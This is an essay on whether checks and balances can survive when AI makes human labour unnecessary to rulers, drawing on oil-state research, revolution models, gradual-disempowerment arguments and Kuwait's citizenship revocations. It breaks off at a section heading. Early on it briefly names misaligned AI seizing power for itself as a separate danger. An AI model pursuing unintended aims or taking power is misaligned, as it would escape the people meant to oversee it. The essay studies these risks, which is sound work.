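# Power sharing after advanced AI: can checks and balances survive when the powerful no longer need human labour?

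## The question and the terms it needs

Checks and balances are the arrangements that keep any one person or body from governing alone. A court can strike down an order, a legislature can withhold money, and voters can remove a government. Rulers, owners and generals have also been limited by their need for other people to carry out their decisions. The problem of power sharing after advanced AI is what happens to checks and balances if that need disappears. "Advanced AI" here means AI systems, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all economically and militarily useful work more cheaply than people can.

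Suppose a president refuses to leave office when the term ends. The unions call a general strike, and two army brigades stay in their barracks. Today, that president would be in trouble within days. Trains would stop, shops would run short of food, and the clerks who pay the loyal units would be on strike too. Officers ordered to clear the streets couldn't be sure their soldiers would obey. The president would have to win some of these people back or leave office. Now suppose the same president, under the same constitution, has factories and ports that run without staff, software that collects revenue and pays the bills, and an army of drones and ground robots that takes its orders from the presidential office. Production continues despite the strike, and hardly any soldiers are left to mutiny. The supreme court may well rule against the president, but it is hard to find anyone whose refusal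 to cooperate with the president would help enforce the ruling.

The first half of that story has recent precedent. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The second half is a supposition about the future. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who expects AI eventually to do most or all human work, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that if AI stayed at its present level for good, she would expect some concentration of power, but within the range already seen in history.

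A second assumption is that the president's machines do what the president wants. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its controllers never intended, might take power for itself. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as a separate danger and ranks it above power concentration by humans, but notes that some of the same dynamics could help either the machines or the humans who control them. Unless stated otherwise, the discussion below assumes obedient machines. Forethought points out that even a perfectly aligned system is a catastrophe if it loyally serves someone staging a coup.

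### Four things people supply

"Dependence on labour" covers several kinds of need, and AI may remove them years apart.

The most familiar reason the powerful need human labour is production. People grow food, drive lorries, write software and nurse the sick, and whoever owns or governs an economy loses output when they stop working.

Tax revenue is different from production, though the two are easy to confuse because the same wage earners provide much of both today. If AI companies boomed while most people had no wages, output would be high and the government would collect its taxes from a few firms. Hadshar compares such a government to an oil-rich autocracy that does not need its citizens' taxes. The government would no longer depend on most of the population, but it would still depend on the firms, which could threaten to move or to withhold their systems.

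Another supply is administration, the work of carrying out decisions, such as issuing permits, paying pensions, keeping registers and drafting orders for ministers to sign. A government that cannot find officials to do this can put few of its decisions into effect. The last supply is armed force, which soldiers and police provide. Unlike the people who provide the other supplies, they can physically remove a ruler as well as disobey one.

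The order in which AI takes over these jobs matters a lot. A long strike could still bring down a government with an automated army and an ordinary economy, even though the government could send machines against the picket lines without relying on soldiers who might hesitate. A government with an automated economy and an ordinary army could outlast the strike, but it would still have to ask soldiers to fire. The president in the example above was safe only because AI had replaced both soldiers and workers.

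*Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on what happens to people once AI outcompetes their labour, predicts that automation within an organisation will start with the most junior jobs and work upward. If so, clerks and privates would be the first to lose the chance to refuse a ruler's orders. The last would be senior people, who are few and whom the ruler probably picked.

Governments are at an early stage of replacing human labour with AI. According to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026), the General Services Administration, the US agency that runs federal buildings and purchasing, announced in April 2026 that it planned to automate a million work hours a year, after cutting nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. A million hours is about 500 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each. Because the cuts came before the automation, the plan is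 weak evidence that machines can do the work of the staff who left. Forethought cites reports that Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, assisted with targeting during the American engagement with Iran. The soldiers and commanders it assisted remain in place and can still refuse.

### How far the dependence has fallen

The largest claims come from the AI developers themselves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's own figure for September 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR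 attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with low confidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust. The same review found that staff use the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Even so, the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by the time of an internal assessment described in IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on labour-market research. Anthropic concedes that a software company so reliant on AI is a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

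Elsewhere the findings conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. A newer Stanford estimate puts the gap at 19%, mostly from slower hiring, though the researchers caution that this is a correlation, according to Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). In France, the credit insurer Coface and a jobs observatory compared occupations and found that ten extra percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch, for experienced staff as much as for beginners, IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment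 among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in US graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of AI-driven losses either. The hiring rate for young Canadians fell further in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for them (from 3.2% to 3%), according to the figures in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

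AI is widely used at work but has so far replaced few workers. IT之家 cites a Danish study of 25,000 workers in which 64% used AI, saved 2.8% of their working time on average, and saw no measurable change in pay or hours. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 US corporate job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number in a workforce of more than 150 million. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* also cites an OECD survey in which employers who use AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it. Even the more pessimistic studies describe reduced hiring in certain office occupations. At the end of 2026, no country could keep running if its people stopped working. That ability is what matters politically, and hiring data measure it only indirectly.

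### Checks, shares and rivalry under rules

A formal check is a limit on power set by law. For example, a mayor may be unable to spend money until the town council approves the budget. An implicit check exists only because the powerful need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people may refuse, leak information, strike or quit. A clerk who refuses to backdate a contract for the mayor is an implicit check, though no statute mentions her. *Liberty by Design* calls these limits "implicit guardrails" and expresses the hope that stronger formal checks can make up for their loss.

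The hope faces a difficulty because formal checks usually depend on implicit ones. The council's vote restrains the mayor because the town treasurer will not release money without it. If software that answers to the mayor replaces the treasurer, the council can still vote, but the vote no longer restrains the mayor. Hadshar describes this problem when she writes of elections and laws that survive on paper but no longer affect what the powerful do. Automation might also shift the formal checks in the executive's favour. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from a legal think tank, takes as its starting hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive against the legislature and the courts unless policy counters the effect.

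Leverage is a broader notion, meaning the ability to make a powerful actor worse off by refusing, leaving, resisting or voting. Hadshar stresses that labour is an unusual form of leverage because a government can lock a worker up but cannot confiscate the capacity to work and give it to someone more cooperative, as it could with land or money.

Power sharing means an arrangement in which several actors hold guaranteed parts of authority or resources that no one of them can withdraw alone. Two sisters who jointly inherit a house share power over it if neither can sell without the other's signature. A father who often lends his son the family car does not share power over it, because he can take back the keys at any time. Much of the argument about life after advanced AI is about whether ordinary people would be in the position of the sisters or the son.

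The term "managed competition" has a well-known meaning in health insurance but no settled one in writing on AI. Enthoven (1993), in *The History and Principles of Managed Competition*, defines it as a purchasing strategy. A sponsor, such as an employer or a public body, acts for a large group of subscribers. It chooses which insurers may take part, sets rules of fairness and adjusts the market so that insurers must compete on price and cannot simply avoid sick customers. *Countervailing Agency*, an article on health policy, quotes his shorter definition, market forces "within a framework of carefully drawn rules". American election campaigns soon used the phrase for other things, and Enthoven protested that it was not a buzzword for anybody to appropriate.

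The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd has argued for "managed strategic competition" between the United States and China, a phrase Axios shortened in the headline *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"* (2022). In *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from his book *The Avoidable War*, Rudd proposes that the two governments agree on procedures around each other's red lines, such as Taiwan, accept open rivalry in fields like technology and ideology, and cooperate on matters such as climate change. Each side would check the other's conduct with its own surveillance, so neither would have to trust the other. Rudd claims only that this would make war less likely, and he assumes throughout that neither side sees a gain in a surprise attack.

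Managed competition here means rivalry among several powerful actors under common rules that forbid certain ways of winning, above all eliminating a rival. In a football league, for example, clubs try to beat one another, but none may bribe the referee or destroy another club's stadium, and there will still be opponents next season. This sense is closer to Rudd's than to Enthoven's. In Enthoven's, a sponsor can expel health insurers that cheat, much as a league can expel a club. States with advanced AI might have no authority above them, and the rules would then hold only as long as the states themselves upheld them.

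### Restraint among the strong and protection of the weak

A treaty between governments can succeed without protecting the people they govern. Suppose three governments with fully automated armies agree not to attack one another's data centres or sabotage one another's AI systems, and to let inspectors look anywhere. All three could keep the agreement for fifty years while one of them stopped feeding its own people, because the treaty doesn't cover how each government treats people inside its borders.

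This example separates two questions that writers on AI and power often treat as one. The first is whether strong actors can restrain one another, and the second is whether anyone protects people who have no strength. Hadshar draws nearly the same distinction in her online notes, *rosehadshar's shortform*. She calls decent treatment between agents on the same level, such as two states, "horizontal kindness", and decent treatment between levels, such as a government and its citizens, "vertical kindness". She suggests that horizontal kindness requires rules and some way of enforcing them, while vertical kindness requires good information passing between the levels and something that keeps the stronger side's conduct in line with the weaker side's interests. The mechanisms she lists include mutual dependence (where each side has hard leverage over the other), rules with enforcement, and shares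 of capital or computing power for ordinary people. She describes the notes as a first pass, and they do not try to show that any of the substitutes for mutual dependence would work.

Either kind of restraint can exist without the other. A single ruler with no rivals might treat everyone generously, but nothing would restrain the ruler, and the weak would be safe only as long as that goodwill lasted. Hadshar worries more about the opposite case. She told Qureshi that AI systems might one day be able to enforce bargains permanently, though she is unsure the technology will allow it. If it does, she said, a few states in which power was already concentrated could divide the world's resources among themselves for good. Those states would restrain one another almost perfectly, but there would be no outside rivals left to conquer or outcompete the worst regimes, as happened to some of them in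 the past.

Automation also affects the two questions to different degrees. A government that no longer needs its own workers still has to worry about another government's missiles, so some reasons for restraint between powerful actors would remain even if human labour were no longer needed. But work and the taxes on it are a large part of what most citizens can withhold.

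## Why needing people has restrained the powerful, and what automation removes

The fear that people would lose their political protection along with their jobs rests on an argument with four steps:

1. People who hold power share it when refusing to share would cost them more.
2. Refusing is costly because other people can stop working or revolt.
3. Advanced AI removes both abilities.
4. The powerful then have no reason to share.

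Its supporters start from different places, and they disagree about who would end up in charge.

Some base the case on history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time dictatorship was the normal form of government. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, starting at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, and industry is a plausible reason. Factory owners have less to fear from voters than landed aristocrats do. Voters can split an estate into small farms that still grow wheat, but they can't split a car factory that way, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from some of what voters want, such as state schools, because they need workers who can read. Refusing voters is also riskier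 for them, because workers in cities can organise easily, conscripts know how to use rifles, and a stoppage at one plant soon hurts the firms it supplies. If machines replaced both workers and conscripts, most of these changes would reverse, and democracy would turn out to have been limited to a short period when it happened to suit the powerful.

Democracy's two-century record is, on its own, weak evidence that it will last. Witch-hunting took off in Europe and died out within about two hundred years, while Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer without a reversal. We would have to count many such trends to know which kind democracy resembles.

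*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and companies now have an incentive to look after ordinary people. People bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would no longer need to educate people in order to tax them, and Drago and Laine expect it to neglect them as many oil states do. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A much larger share would be a sign that the problem had begun.

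Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of the three can function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy without workers. The need for people also limited how bad things could get. A creed that destroyed its believers died out with them, and a regime that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues think that once machines do the work, even presidents and company heads could lose control of the institutions they lead, whereas Drago and Laine expect a few people to stay in charge, at least for a while.

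David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, summed up the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He also said that sharing power could become a burden to a government. People whose only income is a state benefit could get richer only by campaigning for a bigger one, and without jobs they would have all day to do it. This would make politics more unstable, and Duvenaud expects countries that kept their citizens out of politics to have an advantage over those that didn't.

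### How a threat produces democracy

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) presents a well-known formal model of how people gain power by threatening to revolt, developed with the history of Western Europe and Latin America in mind. In the model, a rich elite governs, and the poor majority has no vote but can threaten revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain why the rich and the powerful are so often the same people. The rich can buy power, for example by bribing the army, and those who reach power some other way use it to get rich. It therefore makes little difference in the model whether the owners of AI companies take over the government or the government takes over the companies.

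Acemoglu (2024), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, teaches a simple version. The elite receives a share θ of all income, and the citizens divide the remaining 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt, a share μ of the economy is destroyed, they divide the remaining 1 − μ, and the elite gets nothing. They gain from revolting when 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which means the elite takes more than a revolt would destroy (θ > μ). An elite that wants to survive has to keep revolt from becoming worthwhile, and Acemoglu calls this limit the revolution constraint.

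To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, of which the elite gets 60 and the citizens 40, and a revolution would destroy 40 of that income. Afterwards the citizens would have the remaining 60 a year instead of 40, so they have good reason to revolt. The elite can respond with a concession, repression or democracy.

The elite might concede by handing over 25 in the year of the crisis, which would lift the citizens to 65. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the danger is often temporary. Revolt is most attractive in a recession, when people give up least by leaving their work, and once the recession ends the elite can stop paying. If one year in ten is dangerous, the citizens can expect 65 in that year and 40 in each of the other nine, an average of 42.5. Even if the elite gave away its whole income in every dangerous year, the average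 would reach only 46, still well short of 60. The elite would promise 65 every year to avoid a revolution, but it has a commitment problem, because the citizens have no reason to believe the promise. Drago and Laine similarly worry that autocrats who build welfare states under threat of revolt could later go back to repression.

Repression avoids the need for promises, but it costs money. If soldiers, prisons and lost trade cost the elite 30 a year, it would keep 30 of its 60.

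Under democracy, the citizens set taxes in quiet years as well as dangerous ones. If they vote themselves 25 every year, they have 65, more than the 60 they could get by revolution. The elite keeps 35, which is more than the 30 that repression would leave and much better than nothing. The central result of *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the book-length treatment of the theory, is that elites may create democracy when repression costs too much and nobody believes their promises, because giving people political power makes future redistribution believable.

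Democracy doesn't make redistribution certain, because the elite is still paying 25 a year and may stage a coup to stop. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that very unequal countries are less likely to keep democracy and may swing between democracy and dictatorship.

If drones and automated surveillance cut the cost of repression from 30 to 5, the elite keeps 55 if it represses and 35 if it shares power, so it represses. In this example, the elite switches to repression once it costs less than 25, the amount that democracy would take in tax. This could happen even if the citizens were just as ready to revolt as before. Existing democracies would have a similar problem, because drones and automated surveillance would also make it cheaper to hold on to power after a coup.

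### Greater inequality and weaker citizens

The condition that θ exceeds μ relies on the assumption that any revolution will succeed. That seems doubtful against an automated army. To illustrate, we can extend the simple model by adding a probability of success, p, and assuming that rebels who fail end up with nothing. Revolt is then worthwhile when p(1 − μ) is larger than 1 − θ.

| Elite's share of income (θ) | Share that revolt destroys (μ) | Chance of success (p) | What citizens can expect from revolt, p(1 − μ) | What they have without it, 1 − θ | Does revolt pay? |
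|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Yes |

When the elite takes 60% of income, citizens need at least a two-in-three chance of winning to gain anything by fighting, but when it takes 95%, they have so little to lose that a one-in-twelve chance is enough.

Automation would probably raise θ by moving income from wages to the owners of machines, which would give people more reason to revolt. It would probably also lower p, because drones would replace soldiers who might have changed sides, so a revolt would be less likely to succeed. Whether people would become more or less inclined to revolt depends on which change was larger. The argument from dependence assumes that the fall in p would matter more. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the loss of work alone, and the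 last two rows of the table show that a small difference in p can change the answer.

An elite that understood these sums could avoid revolt by leaving the citizens a share of income slightly above p(1 − μ), because below that level they'd gain by fighting. With μ at 0.40, that share is 42% if a revolt has a 70% chance of success, 6% if it has a 10% chance, and 0.6% if it has a 1% chance. So even a weak threat secures the citizens something, but the amount shrinks along with the chance of success. These shares don't measure how well people would live. If output grew a hundredfold, 0.6% of it would be worth more than 42% of output today. The citizens would be richer than before but have much less power to demand more.

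Whether revolt is worthwhile depends on what happens to rebels who lose. If they went back to their previous share, revolt would be worthwhile whenever θ exceeded μ, however small p was. Harsh punishment therefore makes a low chance of success a strong deterrent. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to strengthen this deterrent, because a state could spot nearly every serious threat early and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising.

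Automation could also change how much a revolution destroys. If rebels seized automated factories intact, along with the means of controlling them, they might lose much less than 40% of the economy, but a long war against drones could destroy far more. The simple condition also treats citizens as one person deciding whether to fight. In a real uprising, each citizen would prefer to let others take the risks, and surveillance would make it harder to find out who else was willing to fight.

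### Whether people would keep some work

Economists' standard argument that machines won't leave people with nothing to do is based on comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still be right to employ him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Likewise, machines that were better than people at every task would still be in limited supply, so it would make sense to use them where their lead was greatest and leave other tasks to people.

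Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts that it would keep many people in work. He told 80,000 Hours that the gain from hiring a person might be too small to justify the trouble. Employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, he said, and the law forbids it anyway. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that a person could eventually make things worse, because in an office designed around AI they would slow the work down and make mistakes that the AI would have to correct.

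Those who did keep jobs might not be able to live on them. Drago and Laine quote a forecast by Matthew Barnett, who put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He gives several ways this could happen. If AI made labour plentiful, machines and buildings would become scarce by comparison, and their owners would collect most of the income. Landowners could do the same. AI could also work for less than people need to feed themselves. Barnett's figures are guesses, and he describes himself as tentatively optimistic that technology will keep complementing human work for some time.

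Workers' power depends less on how many of them have jobs than on how much it would cost to replace them. Suppose a machine can do a day's bookkeeping for $2, and a human bookkeeper keeps her job by accepting $1.90. If she goes on strike, her employer can use the machine and pay only ten cents more a day. Even if every adult in the country had a job on these terms, a general strike would achieve very little.

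The loss of leverage might also come suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While wages are rising, people do the tasks that machines can't yet do, so a strike would be very expensive. If the projection is right, workers would be best placed to demand lasting guarantees shortly before they lost their leverage, when they felt little urgency because wages were high.

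Another objection is that customers will always want a human being for some jobs. Most parents, for example, would probably prefer their children to have a human teacher. Drago and Laine agree, but reply that somebody has to pay for the school. Parents without wages can't, and a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to. The jobs that survive because customers prefer a human being would also tend to give workers little leverage, since a strike by poets, for example, wouldn't bring down a government. Drago and Laine think politics may be one of the occupations AI affects least, since most people will want a human being to do it. That would protect politicians' jobs, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve voters' power over them.

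### Ideas and habits

Automation would leave the powerful with no reason to share only if bargaining was their only reason to do so. Drago and Laine give three causes for states having treated people better over the past few centuries. They credit the ideas of the Enlightenment, the incentives that come from needing productive citizens, and greater wealth, since most earlier societies were too poor to help the needy on a large scale without ruining themselves. AI should increase wealth, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict, so the incentives are the only one of the three that Drago and Laine clearly expect it to remove. If ideas were the main cause, a country that already believed in elections might keep holding them long after its leaders had stopped needing the voters, and its ministers might keep obeying the courts because they had grown up believing they should.

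Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they think incentives win in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris's argument that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that values changed again with industry. They also draw on work by McInnes and colleagues, in which competition between states limits each state to forms of government that let it survive against its neighbours. Bronze weapons were very effective in the ancient world, but bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors monopolised the weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power became less centralised.

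This reply depends on how fiercely states compete. A state with dangerous neighbours may feel it has to give up whatever slows it down, including public debate and expensive pensions. If a state has no serious rivals, or has reliable agreements with them, it can keep its elections out of conviction or habit. Whether strong states restrain one another could therefore affect how they treat their own people, even when no treaty mentions those people.

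Both sides of this dispute have cited the decline of European monarchy. In a reply beneath *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of his and his colleagues' paper, Kulveit argued that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king no longer has any real say in how it's spent.

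Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power so peacefully. Charles I of England defied Parliament and was executed. James II lost his throne to a successor who accepted limits on the crown. The American colonies broke away by force, and Louis XVI of France was executed. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, having seen what could happen if they refused. This account fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well.

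The same discussion also considers the influence of ideas. Most of the best writers were commoners, and they often argued for giving more power to the people. Kings and aristocrats read them, and some were sincerely persuaded. The French court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. With AI, a future ruler could have any number of flatterers who wrote as well as Voltaire. Supporters of popular government could have good writing too, and one commenter hoped that if both sides had equally engaging material, they would have to win people over by being right. But readers would need access to both sides, which a government that controlled the AI systems might not allow.

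### Human purposes without human work

People could lose all their value as workers and still decide what work gets done. When a woman pays a gardener to look after her roses, the gardener's labour serves her purposes. Most people today supply both the labour and the purpose, because they work to benefit themselves and their families. Advanced AI could separate the two, with machines doing all the work and people still choosing what it is for. In that case, humanity would not lose control by giving up work, just as the woman did not lose control by hiring a gardener.

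*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the economic part of this case. Wages would disappear, but if AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to the humans who owned the machines, and AI could invest it for them. The critique's main objection to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is that this leads to extreme concentration of power among a few people, while humanity as a whole keeps control. The few dozen people running the leading companies and governments would have obedient and truthful AI to warn them, so they should be able to cooperate well enough to keep their power. The critique's rough guess is that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

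Kulveit replied that legal ownership may not be enough. Property rights exist because a state enforces them, so people who lived on investments instead of wages would depend on the state even more than they do now. The rejoinder was that property already depends entirely on the state, so moving from wages to investment income needn't make the dependence any worse. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens, which would solve the problem of lost income but give the government power over everyone who needed the payments.

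This disagreement has less bearing on people who own very little, because both sides accept that most people could lose their influence. They disagree mainly about whether the people at the top would lose theirs too. The woman with the roses could direct the gardener's work because she had money to pay him. Someone with no wages and no property would still have goals, but no way to get a machine to pursue them.

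Owners with good intentions could also fall behind rivals without them. An owner who refuses to lie or steal, and who spends part of her fortune protecting vulnerable people, has less left to compete with. If the competition is just wasteful, as an arms race usually is, everyone can gain by agreeing to stop. That agreement is much harder to reach with a rival who wants growth or conquest for its own sake, because stopping would mean giving up what they want.

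Ordinary people might also have their own AI, which Duvenaud regards as the biggest reason for hope. An AI that faithfully served its user could explain which policies threatened that person's rights and help people keep control of their government. But he gave 80,000 Hours two reasons why this might not be enough. First, people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it together, as he thinks may have happened before the First World War. Second, governments might refuse to let citizens have AI that was completely loyal to its user. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help anybody build a bomb, but Duvenaud finds it less clear what would happen if someone asked for help organising a very effective protest. He suspects that the government would keep the full version of the AI for itself and leave the public with a restricted one.

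## Evidence from rulers who needed their people less

No ruler has ever governed without other people's labour, so nobody can test the argument from dependence directly. Researchers have instead studied rulers who could do without some of what their people supplied. Oil states are the closest match to a government funded by taxes on AI companies, because an oil field employs few people relative to the revenue it produces.

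### Does oil hinder democracy?

Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. Specialists on the Middle East had long blamed oil for the region's dictatorships, but almost every government there was authoritarian, so comparing them with one another couldn't show whether oil was the cause. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states worldwide between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. He estimated that oil would lower the score by 1.5 points in a state as reliant on it as Kuwait or Nigeria, whose fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the argument from dependence, because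 farming needs many workers and its income usually reaches private owners before the state.

Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. His main result therefore relies on comparing different countries. This is its weak point, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil.

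Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this weakness by collecting data back to 1800 and comparing each country with itself over time. They found no sign of a curse. They also looked at 53 states that relied on oil or other resources, most of which had become more democratic over time, and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them.

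Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that countries without oil had moved further towards democracy over the same period, so the progress of the oil states proved little. They also thought most of those two centuries were uninformative. No country produced oil before 1860, and only four produced significant amounts as late as 1949. Even then, foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data and compared each country with itself.

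Oil did little to keep dictators in power while foreigners collected the money, and it began to help them when the revenue became theirs. This timing is the best evidence in the research on oil that rulers are constrained by depending on their people. Lall later corrected for missing data, which is common in dictatorships, and sided with Andersen and Ross.

The end of the Cold War could also explain the timing, as Cullen Hendrix discusses in *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018). Dictators without oil may have had to make concessions at home once the superpowers stopped paying them, while dictators with oil still had an income. But this would still be a case of rulers conceding more when they depended more on their people, since foreign aid had given some rulers the outside income that oil gave others.

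If oil money protects dictators, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their average democracy score had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests became more common. The countries showed no sign of moving towards democracy before the peak, which makes it less likely that political upheaval caused both the fall in output and the rise in democracy.

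That possibility still deserves some weight, because revolutions and wars can cut oil production. Andersen and colleagues are therefore cautious about the cause, and they found that the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. The result also offers limited reassurance about a world with advanced AI, because rulers have to rely on taxpayers again when oil fields run down, whereas an automated economy could keep growing.

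Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only in certain periods, such as the years after the price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The evidence supports a real effect on dictatorships since about 1980, but it doesn't show that oil destroys established democracies.

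### Norway and Kuwait

Norway is the obvious reason to hope that checks and balances can survive oil wealth. In the mid-1990s its fuel exports were worth 13.5% of GDP, close to Syria's 15%, yet Norway was among the most democratic countries in the world and Syria was a dictatorship. Norwegian men gained the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, long before oil production began in 1971. When the money arrived, Norway already had courts, parties and a competent civil service to control it, and voters who could punish a government for stealing it.

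Wealth probably helped too. Ross used his model to predict how discovering an oil field worth $10 billion a year would affect a country of twenty million people. The country would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He saw no harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

But Norway's government has always depended on its people's work. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes, and a general strike would still be a disaster for the government. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can handle a large income that few people work for, but not whether they would survive if nobody's work mattered.

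Kuwait got its oil money before it had comparable institutions. Its rulers had once relied on merchants for revenue, and Ross cites research by the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made them less accountable to those merchants. The state now gives citizens free health care, housing support and, in many cases, government jobs, and charges them no income tax. These benefits depend on citizenship, which the government can take away.

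Kuwait has recently revoked citizenship on a huge scale. The emir dissolved parliament in May 2024, and the interior minister has defended a new citizenship law as a way to stop abuse of welfare benefits, according to Semafor's *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (2026). Revocations rose quickly from October 2024. By April 2026 an independent monitor had counted 71,059 cases, equal to 4.6% of the citizen population, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate*. One academic, who spoke to the magazine anonymously, estimated that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000 once wives, children and grandchildren were included.

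Kuwait's government says it is removing people who obtained their nationality by fraud, and some cases support this. One man had registered 74 fake children and grandchildren, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships*, which also reports the government's assurance that women who lose their citizenship this way keep their jobs and salaries. But fraud doesn't seem to explain every case. In July 2026 one decree revoked the nationality of six people, five of them activists in exile, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026). Wealth may not offer much protection. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reports that Gulf media named a billionaire among the 415 people in the October 2026 decrees. Kuwait has an appeals committee,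 but a UN human rights official quoted in The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship* objected that people couldn't challenge the decisions in court.

Oil alone can't explain the revocations, because Kuwait was already rich in the decades when it had one of the most assertive parliaments in the Gulf and far fewer people lost their nationality. The benefits were generous before and after 2024, but once parliament was gone, no elected body could stop the government from deciding who was entitled to them. People living on payments from an automated economy would be in much the same position without an independent court or legislature to protect their claim.

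### Riots and rifles

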